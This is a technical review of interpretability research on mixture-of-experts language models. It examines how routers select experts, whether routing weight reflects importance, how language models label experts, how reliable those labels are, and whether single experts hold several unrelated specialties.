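*MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) measured how often DeepSeekMoE's router selected each of the 64 routed experts on several kinds of text, including English books, code, French questions and school mathematics problems. Within a domain, very few experts together handled over 50% of the routing decisions, and most experts showed little preference for any domain. The busiest experts could differ from one domain to another, unlike those in a standing committee.

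They then compared the usual output of six routed experts with the output of the highest-weighted expert alone. The cosine similarity between the two hidden states reached 0.95 in some layers, and using only the top expert raised perplexity by only 5%. They conclude that the top expert closely approximates all six.

The cosine similarity is weak evidence for this, because both vectors include the hidden state from before the experts ran. Suppose that this earlier state has length 10, the top expert alone would add a vector of length 3, and the full set of experts would add a different vector of length 3, with all three vectors at right angles to one another. The two expert outputs have a cosine similarity of 0, but the resulting hidden states have a cosine similarity of 100/109, or about 0.92.

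The small rise in perplexity is better evidence, but the 5% may refer to the logarithm of perplexity, which is what the chart plots. In that case, a perplexity of 10 would rise to 11.2. Either way, the result is about how many experts each token needs. The top expert changes from token to token, so one expert per token could be enough even if the model needed all 64 over a whole text.

The top expert may not be special either. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed active experts from OLMoE for single tokens of Wikipedia text, starting with the one that had the highest weight. In the layers they tested among the first ten, removing seven of the eight active experts, which left only the one with the lowest weight, raised the average prediction error by less than 0.083, equivalent to a 9% rise in perplexity. The effect was larger in the last layer,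 where removing two experts raised the error by 0.155 and removing seven raised it by 0.431, equivalent to a 54% rise in perplexity.

#### Does routing weight show which experts matter?

If a committee's share of the routing weight reflected its share of the work, removing an expert with a high average weight should do more damage than removing one with a low average weight. Engmann and colleagues tested this in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They ranked each token's active experts by four measures:

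- how often the router selects the expert across the whole text
- its average router weight when selected
- the size of its output
- how much its activations vary

They removed the highest-ranked expert for 200 tokens at a time, then the lowest-ranked one instead, and compared the increases in prediction error. They did this for every measure in five layers of each model, and none of the 60 combinations showed a reliable difference.

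Ranking experts by their routing weight for the token worked only in OLMoE's last layer, and even there the average difference was 0.23 standard deviations. The samples were too small to rule out weak effects elsewhere, but routing weight is clearly a poor guide to which of a token's active experts matters most.

This is consistent with the damage in the committee experiment. Engmann and colleagues removed an expert for one token and measured only the effect on the next prediction. Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed the committee while the model processed and answered a whole question, so errors could spread from earlier tokens to later ones through attention.

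### Domain experts and driver experts

*What Gets Activated* separates an expert's preference for a domain from its influence on the model's output. It tests Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on emotions in television dialogue, MMLU questions and school mathematics problems. "General" experts, which have no clear domain preference, account for most activations in all three tasks.

The study identifies "domain experts" with the score

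score(E, D) = (1 − H) × A

where A is how often the router selects expert E in domain D, and H measures how uncertain the router is about the choice. To find "driver experts", the researchers change an expert's router score by one unit and measure how much the model's predictions change. Driver experts were most influential around the middle layers.

The researchers then multiplied each group's router scores by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. The table gives the accuracy for two of the tasks.

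| Task and model | Unchanged | Domain experts raised | Domain experts lowered | Driver experts raised | Driver experts lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mixtral | 80.1% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 82.1% | 75.2% |
| Mathematics, DeepSeekMoE | 84.6% | 86.8% | 81.3% | 86.8% | 75.8% |
| Mathematics, Qwen1.5-MoE | 81.2% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 75.0% |
| Emotions, Mixtral | 51.4% | 54.6% | 44.1% | 56.9% | 43.1% |
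| Emotions, DeepSeekMoE | 60.8% | 62.4% | 55.3% | 64.4% | 51.5% |
| Emotions, Qwen1.5-MoE | 61.3% | 62.5% | 54.2% | 64.3% | 50.3% |

Lowering the driver experts hurt performance the most on both tasks, though on MMLU no adjustment changed accuracy by much more than two points. This supports the idea that some experts have more influence than others, but there was no comparison with random experts. In mathematics, the results for raising domain experts and raising driver experts are identical to four decimal places in all three models. Two different groups of experts would be very unlikely to match this closely, so either the groups were the same or the table contains an error.

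The domain score, like the score Do and colleagues used, doesn't compare domains, so an expert in a standing committee could count as a "domain expert" in all three domains.

On MMLU, driver experts respond to words such as "what", "how" and "therefore", much like the committee members in the case study. The two kinds of expert are less clearly separated in the other tasks. Their word lists both include "sum" and "average" in mathematics, and "dumped" in the television dialogue.

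### Features are spread over all the experts

In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B into about a million features per layer, then calculated how much each expert contributed to each feature. An expert "dominates" a feature if it supplies at least a fifth of the feature's activation, on average over a large body of text.

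| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features dominated by exactly one expert | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Median number of features per expert | 8,020 | 7,395 | 7,835 |
| Smallest number for any expert | 362 | 224 | 83 |
| Links held by the ten experts with the most features | 24.6% | 20.1% | 30.1% |

Each link connects an expert to a feature it dominates. The links are unevenly divided among the 128 experts, though every expert has some. The ten experts with the most links hold more than the 7.8% they would have under an equal split. Most pairs of experts have almost no features in common.

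Each feature depends on only a few experts, but the main contributors differ from feature to feature. In layer 30, the largest contributor supplies 51% of a feature's activation on average, while the highest router weight for a token averages only 23%. Features for text structure are also spread across many experts. Zhuo and colleagues used a language model to group the 128 experts in layer 30 by their features, and 21 fell into a group for punctuation, document layout and other aspects of text form.

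These results are compatible with high routing shares because routing weight counts a common feature every time it occurs, whereas Zhuo and colleagues count each feature once. For example, one expert could process 40% of all tokens but drive only 0.2% of the features, if it drove two very common features and the other experts drove 998 rare ones.

The choice of text matters too. Zhuo and colleagues used 1.5 billion tokens, which can reveal specialties that never appear at the end of an exam question. Domains also don't all rely on the same busy experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* found experts with an unusually large share of one domain's neurons in every layer and domain it examined.

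An expert can belong to a committee and still have a narrow specialty. The committee study numbers Qwen3's layers from one, but Zhuo and colleagues may number them from zero. If they do, the committee in their layer 30 is experts 24, 57 and 92, and they describe expert 57 as specializing in front-end web code. If they also start from one, the committee is experts 40, 65 and 116, and they describe expert 40 as specializing in competitive programming. In either case, one committee member mostly drives features for a particular kind of code, even though the router favours it at the end of questions on nearly every subject.

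## Can one expert's job be stated in a sentence?

Herbst and colleagues argue that most experts' jobs are as easy to describe as that of the committee member for web code. In their view, experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in mathematical formulas, rather than specializing in broad subjects or simply detecting tokens. Zhuo and colleagues use a different method and find experts for subfields, such as Java programming or geometry. Both studies have language models write the descriptions.

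### Writing and testing a label

Herbst and colleagues label an expert in four steps.

1. They collect two million tokens from the Pile in passages of 32 tokens, one per document. They score each passage by the expert's largest contribution, g‖E(x)‖, to any token in it.
2. They keep the 40 passages with the highest scores.
3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview reads 20 of these passages, in which the expert's tokens are marked. It also sees which words the expert's output promotes most, according to the logit lens. It then writes a label of 3 to 12 words.
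4. In a separate step, the same model reads the label, ten more of the expert's top passages, and ten passages on which other experts in the layer were active. It decides for each passage whether the marked tokens fit the label.

The result is an F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P (precision) is the fraction of accepted passages that really belong to the expert, and R (recall) is the fraction of the expert's ten passages that the model accepts.

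Herbst and colleagues did this for the 1,088 routed experts in 14 layers across OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most experts scored above 0.8, and those in Qwen3 often scored above 0.9.

A label can score 0.8 and still be vague. A model that accepted all 20 passages would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. If it accepted all ten correct passages and half of the wrong ones, it would reach 0.8. Labels that are too narrow do badly. In all five failures that Herbst and colleagues analyse, the label was too specific or missed what the passages had in common. One expert in OLMoE's last layer promotes ordinary verbs after words such as "to" and "can", but its label mentioned only verbs of achievement and overcoming. The model accepted one of the ten correct passages and none of the wrong ones, so the score was 0.18.

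Vague labels are common in early layers. About a third of the labels for OLMoE's layer 1 begin with "Mid-word", and many of these also mention proper nouns and technical terms. These labels may be accurate, but they hardly distinguish one expert from another.

### Four kinds of role

Herbst and colleagues sort the labels into four roles.

| Role | Example | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Word parts | OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Responds to chemical and biological suffixes, such as "amine" in "glutamine", and promotes further word pieces |
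| Syntax | ERNIE-4.5, layer 15, expert 0 | Responds to "and" in "boots and the like" and promotes "like" and "alike" |
| Subject knowledge | OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Works in patents and legal documents and promotes words such as "inventor" |
| Formatting | OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Works in formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and promotes closing brackets |

Some experts are narrower still. One in Qwen3's layer 44 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Another, expert 59 in OLMoE's layer 14, completes role-playing game jargon. The router mostly sends it common words such as "and", "of" and "into", so a list of its input tokens would make it look like an expert for function words, but its output promotes "raid", "spell" and "dungeon".

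The scores for these labels test only part of each label. Expert 17 in layer 15 is labeled as closing LaTeX environments by predicting closing braces, and the label scored a perfect 1.0. But the model that tested the label was given only the passages and the marked tokens, not the words that the expert promotes. It could have got every answer right by recognizing LaTeX, so the label "mathematical notation" might have scored just as well. The evidence that the expert predicts closing braces comes from the logit lens, not from the score.

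A label can pass the test and still misdescribe the expert, as happened with expert 60 in OLMoE's layer 9. Its label, "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", scored 0.88. Herbst and colleagues examined the expert more closely and concluded that it detects spelling patterns. It responds most to fragments such as "iy", "az" and "awa", which are common in these names, and promotes fragments that look similar. The label predicts where the expert is active, but wrongly suggests that it responds to culture or geography.

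#### Comparison with routing counts

The labels can also be compared with OLMoE's routing counts, because both cover layer 7. Muennighoff and colleagues listed the words most closely tied to selected experts in that layer, and Herbst and colleagues later labelled the same layer using contributions instead of counts.

| Expert in layer 7 | Words with high routing shares | Label, in short |
|---|---|---|
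| 3 | "brother", "daughter", "husband" | Family members and relationships |
| 7 | "Jesus", "Holy", "Christ" | Religious and biblical terms |
| 27 | Cyrillic and Devanagari letters | Characters outside the basic Latin set, and punctuation |
| 37 | "Sunday", "Christmas", "rugby" | Names in sporting, temporal and biographical contexts |
| 43 | "Iraq", "Lebanon", "Egypt" | Countries, conflict and borders |
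| 4 | "sq", "PCR", "median" | Numbers and identifiers in code, mathematics and data |
| 23 | "Therefore", "So", "But" | Punctuation and line breaks between questions and answers |

The first five labels agree well with the routing counts, the sixth agrees partly, and the last describes something else. This is good evidence that the language model did not just invent the labels, at least for experts with a clear theme. OLMoE's developers had picked these experts as examples, so agreement may be weaker for the rest of the layer.

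### Trigger words and target words

An expert's label is based on passages drawn from the 40 where it contributes most strongly, which are the top 0.06% of the 62,500 passages in two million tokens. The ten test passages come from the same 40, so a high F1 score is little evidence of what the expert does on the other passages.

Herbst and colleagues therefore also tested some labels on new text. They picked ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers. For each expert, they had Gemini write 20 short test cases from the label alone, then checked the cases by hand. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. For the expert on role-playing games, one case was "The boss has a high resistance to physical", with "damage" as the target.

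They then calculated how much each expert in the layer directly raised the target's score:

contribution to target t = LN(v) · w_t

Here v is the expert's output times its router weight, w_t is the vector for word t in the model's final matrix, and LN is a linear approximation of the normalization step before that matrix. In most cases, the expert with the matching label contributed the most or was among the top eight. On control prompts, which Gemini had written for other experts in the same layer, 80% of the time the router did not select the expert.

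The 80% figure alone is not evidence of specialization. OLMoE's router selects 8 of 64 experts, so it would leave out a random expert 87.5% of the time. It selected the experts on the control prompts slightly more often than chance. A place in the top eight is also weak evidence. Only eight experts are active and the others contribute nothing, so a top-eight rank shows little more than that the router selected the expert and its output did not lower the target's score.

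The matched prompts are more convincing. The router consistently selected the right expert for sentences that Gemini wrote without seeing the expert's passages, and the expert often contributed more to the target than any other in its layer. The labels therefore predict something about new text. But Gemini wrote typical examples of each label, so the test could not reveal jobs the label leaves out.

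### Dividing a feature among the experts

Zhuo and colleagues start from features of the layer's output instead of whole passages. Their sparse autoencoder turns the output y of a layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B into features, of which at most 100 are active for any token, and then tries to rebuild y from them. Each feature i has a vector wᵢ and a constant bᵢ, and its activation, when it is active, is

fᵢ = wᵢ · y + bᵢ

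Substituting the weighted sum of expert outputs, y = Σ gⱼEⱼ(x), into the formula gives

fᵢ = Σ gⱼ (wᵢ · Eⱼ(x)) + bᵢ

Each term in the sum belongs to one expert, so the activation splits exactly into the experts' contributions and a constant. This works because nothing nonlinear happens between the experts' outputs and the feature's activation. Zhuo and colleagues ignore negative contributions and define expert j's contribution to feature i as

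cᵢⱼ = max(0, gⱼ wᵢ · Eⱼ(x))

They divide this by the total for all selected experts to get the expert's share for that token. They then average the share over all tokens on which the feature is active to measure how much the feature generally depends on the expert.

This measure accounts for the direction of an expert's output, unlike the output's length, which Herbst and colleagues use. Even a very large output contributes nothing to a feature if it is at right angles to the feature's vector.

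#### Contribution and router weight

Zhuo and colleagues ranked the eight selected experts by router weight for each token, and separately by contribution for each active feature. The table shows the averages for layer 30.

| Rank | Router weight | Contribution to a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23.1% | 51.2% |
| 2nd | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 3rd | 13.7% | 11.5% |
| 8th | 7.4% | 0.5% |

The expert that contributes most is not necessarily the one with the largest router weight. Ignoring negative contributions makes the second column somewhat steeper, but this affects only 1.3 of the eight experts on average in this layer.

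Some of the steepness comes from ranking the contributions. If the eight contributions were random numbers drawn from the same exponential distribution, the largest would average 34% of the total. It is more telling that the same expert tends to contribute most to a feature every time. This fits the finding that 57% to 62% of features have exactly one dominant expert, meaning one whose average share is at least a fifth. If the same eight experts were always active and contributed equally, each would supply only 12.5%, below this threshold.

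The division is exact for the autoencoder's features, but those features describe the layer imperfectly. In layer 30, the autoencoder fails to reproduce 25.1% of the variance in the output, compared with 12.6% in layer 4 and 7.6% in layer 46. Zhuo and colleagues also note that an autoencoder can split one feature into several or absorb one into another.

### Experts for Java, web pages and geometry

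To describe an expert, Zhuo and colleagues take up to 2,000 of the features for which it is a main contributor. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 writes a short description of each feature from the words it promotes or suppresses and from ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five sampled at random from the others. Zhuo and colleagues added the random passages because the strongest ones were often so alike that GPT-5.5 described only their surface pattern.

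This method can find functions that token lists would miss. One feature is active only at the "<=" sign in a binary search, an algorithm that repeatedly halves a sorted list. A list of tokens would show only the sign, but GPT-5.5 described the feature as "Binary search loop condition".

For four experts in layer 30, GPT-5.5 also judged whether each feature description fit the expert's main theme. For comparison, it judged 2,000 descriptions from the other 127 experts.

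| Expert | Theme | Descriptions that fit | Other experts' descriptions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Web front ends | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

The same judge assessed both groups, so a lenient judge can't explain differences this large. These experts clearly have narrower specialties than "code" or "mathematics". But Zhuo and colleagues chose the four as examples, and other experts may have less consistent themes.

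The table also doesn't show that expert 50 handles most of the Java features, so it is safer to say only that the expert mostly does Java. If every expert were a main contributor to the layer's average of 9,170 features, expert 50 would have about 7,950 Java features and the other 127 experts together about 22,000. Roughly three quarters of the links between experts and Java features would then involve other experts. The estimate is rough because experts differ in size and some of the 1.9% may be misjudgements.

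#### How the experts are distributed

GPT-5.5 then gave each of the layer's 128 experts a label of at most nine words, based on how often words appeared in that expert's feature descriptions. Finally, it sorted the labels into groups.

| Group | Experts | Example of a label |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 28 | "command-line software configuration and system administration" |
| Text form | 21 | "sentence endings and punctuation formatting" |
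| Mathematics and reasoning | 20 | "coordinate and Euclidean geometry" |
| Applied science | 18 | "food chemistry and nutrition" |
| Language | 8 | "idioms and figurative comparisons" |
| Culture and recreation | 7 | "entertainment media metadata and reviews" |
| Entities and identifiers | 7 | "programming identifier and variable names" |
| Safety and advice | 5 | "refusal constructions and safety request framing" |
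| Commerce | 5 | "monetary amounts and pricing calculations" |
| Society and law | 5 | "legal documents and proceedings" |
| Time and place | 4 | "physical geography and weather" |

Thirty-six experts specialize in text form, language, or entities and identifiers rather than in a subject such as biology or law, so a study that compares only subjects has no category for them. Some labels also combine unrelated themes. Expert 72, for example, covers both coding algorithms and physical fitness.

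Zhuo and colleagues suggest that computing and mathematics have many experts because these subjects make up a large part of the training data, but they can't check this because Alibaba has not published Qwen3's data mix. The text they used to train the autoencoder could also contribute, since a quarter of it was reasoning examples, which are often about mathematics or code. An autoencoder trained on more novels and news might have found more features for culture and society, and some labels might have changed as a result.

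### Tasks or topics?

Herbst and colleagues emphasize the operations experts perform, such as closing a bracket, while most of Zhuo and colleagues' labels for experts name a topic or a type of text.

Part of the difference comes from the labelling. Gemini received the words an expert promoted and instructions to describe its computational role. GPT-5.5 received only counts of how often each word occurred in the feature descriptions. Suppose an expert's features were "closing a Java method", "ending a Java import" and "closing a Java class". The most frequent word would be "Java", so the label would probably be about Java, even if all three features served to end a piece of code. An expert can therefore specialize both in Java and in particular operations within it.

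The studies also examine different layers and models. Zhuo and colleagues label the experts of only one layer, but the method can be used on other models. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2026) also uses autoencoder features to measure how much experts specialize, and finds that specialization does not rise steadily during training.

### How far can one trust the automatic labels?

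People and language models readily find patterns in any set of top passages. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated single units of a network. They found patterns in 80% of these sets, compared with 82% for random directions, which correspond to no unit, and 14% for random sentences. One unit had three convincing but incompatible descriptions, depending on which collection of text the sentences came from.

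Automatic scores have a similar weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). In many settings, descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as those from trained models. Even a random network gives similar inputs similar outputs, so its features can follow patterns that are easy to describe. Experts could too, since a random router also sends similar hidden states to the same experts. Labelling the experts of an untrained model would show how much of the 0.8 comes from training.

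Scores for individual labels can also be unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of scoring descriptions of autoencoder features. The least reliable was "fuzzing", in which a language model judges whether marked tokens fit a description, much like the test by Herbst and colleagues. When the researchers reworded the descriptions, only about a quarter of the variation in fuzzing scores reflected stable differences between features. Average scores changed much less. If this carries over to experts, the high average in Herbst and colleagues' study is more trustworthy than the difference between one expert's 0.82 and another's 0.88.

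The test passages can themselves reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. A rule based only on whether the middle token was marked, without the description, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models doing the scoring. Herbst and colleagues cut their passages at random, so this particular clue should be absent. Scoring each expert's passages with another expert's label would be a simple safeguard, but they report no such comparison.

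### Changing the experts

Both studies calculate what an expert adds to the output. This doesn't show what the model would do without that expert, because other experts or later layers might make up for the loss. Finding out requires an intervention, such as removing the expert and running the model again.

Ternovtsii and Bilak switched off individual experts in one of their small models. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert in layer 6 lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This is consistent with the expert specializing in medical language, but the result comes from a single prompt in a model with 1,024 tiny experts per layer.

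Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested the model that Zhuo and colleagues had studied. In each of 16 middle layers, they identified the expert that the router most often ranked first when processing words for a concept, then raised that expert's router score. Promoting the experts selected with Chinese religious words made English religious words 7.1 times as likely as promoting random experts did. The Chinese and English words do not overlap, so the experts must respond to something more general than particular tokens.

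However, the probability of religious words rose only to 0.8%, and the generated text hardly changed. Among the nine concepts tested, the effect was strong for religion and money, weak for law, and not reliable for the other six, including medicine and food. The boost also gave the chosen experts far more weight than usual. At a weight typical of a first-choice expert, religious words were still 3.45 times as likely as in the unchanged model, but at an equal share of one eighth the effect disappeared.

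When Athmaram and colleagues instead removed one such expert where the router had selected it naturally, they found no reliable loss specific to the concept. An expert can therefore push the model towards a concept without being necessary for it. Engmann and colleagues similarly found that OLMoE tolerates the loss of most of a token's active experts in many layers. They also found that removing one expert moved the hidden state 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first, so even an accurate label for an early expert may describe a very small effect.

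In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) blocked six groups of 16 experts in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. They chose the groups by routing and fixed their predictions in advance. Only the Arabic group passed their strictest test. Blocking it raised perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49 and affected other languages much less. Blocking the groups for mathematics, code, Spanish or Chinese also hurt the model's performance on the matching text, but not selectively enough to pass.

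This is weaker evidence against narrow experts than it seems. For each group, the researchers appear to have blocked the same 16 expert numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer is unrelated to expert 30 in another, so each group would mix experts with many different jobs. A fairer test of the labels would choose experts separately in each layer, remove them, and check whether the model gets worse at the labelled task but not at others.

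## Does one expert hold several unrelated jobs?

*RouterInterp* argues that an expert usually handles several largely unrelated topics, so a single-theme label such as "Family members and relationships" is the wrong way to describe most experts. Some of the labels that Zhuo and colleagues obtained for layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B combine unrelated topics, such as "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics" for expert 3 and "Python competitive programming and Star Wars" for expert 111.

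Experts have to combine topics because text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts. *RouterInterp* calls these categories micro-domains and uses sparse autoencoder features as a stand-in for them. Its autoencoder for a layer of gpt-oss-20b has 131,072 features, and the layer has 32 experts. Even if every feature went to only one expert, the average expert would handle 4,096 of them. In OLMoE, with 32,768 features and 64 experts, the average would be 512.

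The open question is which categories end up together. The paper sets out two hypotheses:

- Under the domain specialization hypothesis, an expert takes related categories. One expert might handle anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, and a person could call it a medical expert.
- Under the superposed specialization hypothesis, an expert takes categories that are mostly unrelated. The name comes from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons.

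Experts specialize under both hypotheses. If a layer had as many experts as there are categories, each expert could handle one category, and the two hypotheses would predict the same thing.

### Why unrelated categories might share an expert

A router can group unrelated categories even though it only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix. Suppose two perpendicular directions in the hidden state, u and v, represent C++ code and spices. If an expert's row in the router matrix is u + v, a token with either feature gets a score of 1 and a token with neither gets 0. *RouterInterp* describes an expert that responds to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

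One reason the paper gives for why training might favour such combinations is that they reduce interference. When two categories are active in the same token, neurons that serve both will mix up their outputs. An expert can therefore use the same neurons for categories that almost never occur together. C++ and spices rarely come up together, so they would interfere less than anatomy and diseases, which often do.

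This argument leaves out that related categories can share computation when they are grouped in one expert. An expert that stores facts about the heart could use them for both anatomy and heart disease. Theory alone doesn't settle whether a model gains more by avoiding interference or by sharing computation.

The other reason is load balancing. If the penalty is computed over only a few texts at a time, the router has to spread each subject over all the experts, as in the earlier example of a batch that contains only code, so every expert receives some of every subject. *RouterInterp* notes that OLMoE trained on batches of 4 million tokens, which would include many subjects, so this argument depends on developers computing the penalty over smaller parts of a batch. Even then, an expert that receives tokens from every subject doesn't necessarily have several unrelated jobs, because an expert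 that handles only commas would receive them too.

### Counting clusters of meaning

To test the hypotheses, the researchers picked the 20 features that most strongly favour the selection of each expert and checked how similar their meanings were. They started from the expert's margin,

mᵢ = sᵢ − τᵢ

where sᵢ is the expert's router score and τᵢ is the k-th highest score among the other experts. The router selects the expert when the margin is positive. The test then has four steps.

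1. For each token, estimate how much each active feature adds to the margin, by multiplying the feature's activation by the effect of its direction on the margin.
2. Average the positive contributions over tokens that the expert receives, and subtract the average over tokens that it doesn't receive. Features with a large difference favour this expert specifically. Each feature can belong to only one expert's list.
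3. Have a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it most.
4. Turn the descriptions into vectors, sort them into about 50 clusters by similarity, and count how many clusters the expert's 20 features fall into.

According to the paper, a pure domain expert would occupy one cluster, and an expert with 20 unrelated features would occupy close to 20. Experts occupied an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

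Even features chosen at random would sometimes fall into the same cluster. If the 50 clusters are equally large, a random feature misses a given cluster with probability 49/50, and 20 random features all miss it with probability (49/50)²⁰, or about 0.668. The expected number of occupied clusters is therefore

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

An expert's features are more coherent than a random list of features, but they are far from forming the single cluster expected of a pure domain expert. *RouterInterp* takes this as evidence for superposed specialization.

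#### What the count depends on

The count depends on both the number of features and the number of clusters. The table shows the count expected by chance for other choices of these numbers, calculated with the same formula.

| Features per expert | Clusters | Expected number occupied at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 50 | 16.6 |
| 20 | 500 | 19.6 |
| 45 | 50 | 29.9 |

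The number of clusters we should expect a domain expert to occupy also depends on how many clusters there are. With ten, all of medicine might fall into one. With 500, anatomy, drugs and surgery would probably have clusters of their own, and a purely medical expert could occupy nearly 20. The researchers chose 50 using a standard measure of how well clusters are separated, but clusters of this size may not match what people would call a domain. Running the test on an artificial medical expert, made from 20 randomly chosen medical features, would show how many clusters to expect for a real one.

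The figure of 16.6 also assumes that the clusters are equal in size. If ten of the 50 clusters contained 70% of the features, random lists would occupy only 13.2 clusters on average, much closer to the experts' 11.3. Shuffling the real features among the experts would give a fairer baseline.

An average of about 11 clusters is also compatible with a clear main theme. If nine of an expert's 20 features were in one cluster and the other 11 were scattered at random over the rest, the expert would occupy 10.9 clusters on average. If each of the 20 features were equally likely to come from any of 15 clusters, the average would be 11.2. The counts are almost the same, although only the first expert has a main theme. Reporting the share of features in each expert's largest cluster would distinguish these cases.

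Zhuo and colleagues found a main theme in each of the four experts they checked in Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 59% to 87% of an expert's features fitting its theme. The rest of the layer looks more mixed. At least ten of its 128 labels join topics with no obvious connection, such as "programming string manipulation and recipes" or "mechanical engineering specifications and botanical morphology". The true number could be higher, because labels were limited to nine words and the instructions were to keep only the most prominent themes.

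#### One operation or many topics?

The clusters group features by what their descriptions mean, which may not match what the expert does with them. Suppose an expert closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, C++ code, legal citations and lists of ingredients. Its features would fall into four clusters, and the test would count four unrelated categories, even though the expert performs a single operation. Herbst and colleagues argue that many experts are like this.

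*RouterInterp* raises this possibility itself, asking whether experts group tokens with similar content or tokens that need similar processing. The cluster test can only detect similar content, so it is good evidence against experts specializing in a single subject but weaker evidence that they have several unrelated jobs.

### Describing an expert by many features

The paper's method for describing experts, also called RouterInterp, uses the same features. For each expert, it takes the 45 features with the highest scores and collects two groups of passages for each feature. The feature is active in both groups, but the router selects the expert in only one. This contrast matters because a feature can be active on many tokens that the expert never receives. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 then reads the passages and writes a single description of the expert, merging features that show the same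 pattern and listing the others separately.

The description of expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers picked at random, lists four kinds of text:

- physical injuries, such as "bruised" and "blister"
- code, formulas, legal citations and other technical writing
- the ends of brand names and technical terms
- electronic components, such as "diode" and "resistor"

Injuries and electronic components have no obvious connection. The second item on the list is broad enough that it could apply to a large share of all text, so only some of the listed jobs are narrow.

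#### How well the descriptions predict routing

To test a description, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reads it along with 100 new passages. The router selects the expert for at least one token in 15 of these passages and for none in the other 85. Every passage has highlighted tokens, with the tokens chosen at random in those 85. Luna judges whether any highlighted token fits the description in context. Two people repeated the task on 150 examples. Their answers matched each other's 81% of the time and Luna's 86% of the time, so Luna seems to be an adequate judge.

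The researchers compared several kinds of description by F1 score. The figures are averages over the layers they tested.

| Basis of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| None (accept every passage) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages with the expert's largest contributions | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Passages with the expert's highest router weights | 0.42 | not reported |
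| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The first row follows from the proportions. Accepting every passage gives a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 1, so F1 = 2 × 0.15 / 1.15 = 0.26. The method in the second row uses a fixed list of tokens instead of a language model, and accepts a passage if any highlighted token is on the list. The third row repeats the method of Herbst and colleagues.

RouterInterp scored highest in every layer of both models, but much of the routing remains unexplained. On gpt-oss-20b, one version of the method had an average precision of 0.47, so more than half of the passages it accepted were wrong, and a recall of 0.64, so it missed about a third of the right ones.

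Part of the loss comes from putting the features into words. When the researchers skipped the descriptions and trained simple classifiers to predict routing directly from the features, they got an F1 of 0.73 for single tokens in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 from token identity. In layer 11 of OLMoE, the scores were 0.74 and 0.56. Even these classifiers lacked some information, because the autoencoders read the hidden state before the layer's attention step and the router acts after it.

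#### Does a longer list support the hypothesis?

Descriptions based on more features predicted routing better, although the gain from 25 to 45 features was only about 0.03. The classifiers also improved with more features per token. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, their score rose from 0.19 with one feature to 0.73 with 128. *RouterInterp* interprets this as a sign that experts respond to several distinct concepts.

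But related concepts would produce the same pattern. A medical expert might respond to anatomy, drugs, symptoms and surgery, and a description listing all four would predict its routing better than one listing only anatomy. Showing that the concepts are unrelated would require comparing the full list with an equally long list of features from the expert's main theme. If the second list predicted the routing just as well, a single domain would be enough to explain it.

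### Labels that fit only the peaks

Herbst and colleagues reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but their method scores only 0.31 on OLMoE in the comparison above. The labels for 19% of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored exactly zero.

Herbst and colleagues' score measures only whether a label fits the expert's peaks, while the other test uses everything the router sends to the expert.

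Suppose that 5% of the tokens an expert receives come from patents, where its contribution is 10 per token. The other 95% come from many other topics, where its contribution is 2. The 40 passages with the largest contributions will all be about patents, so a language model will label the expert "patents". If the test passages come from the same 40, the label can score a perfect 1.0. On a random sample of the tokens the expert receives, it will recognize only 5%. Even if it never accepts a wrong token, its F1 is

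2 × 1 × 0.05 / (1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.10

The label would also cover only 21% of the expert's total contribution. For every 100 tokens, patents account for 5 × 10 = 50 and the other topics for 95 × 2 = 190.

#### Does the label have to predict every selection?

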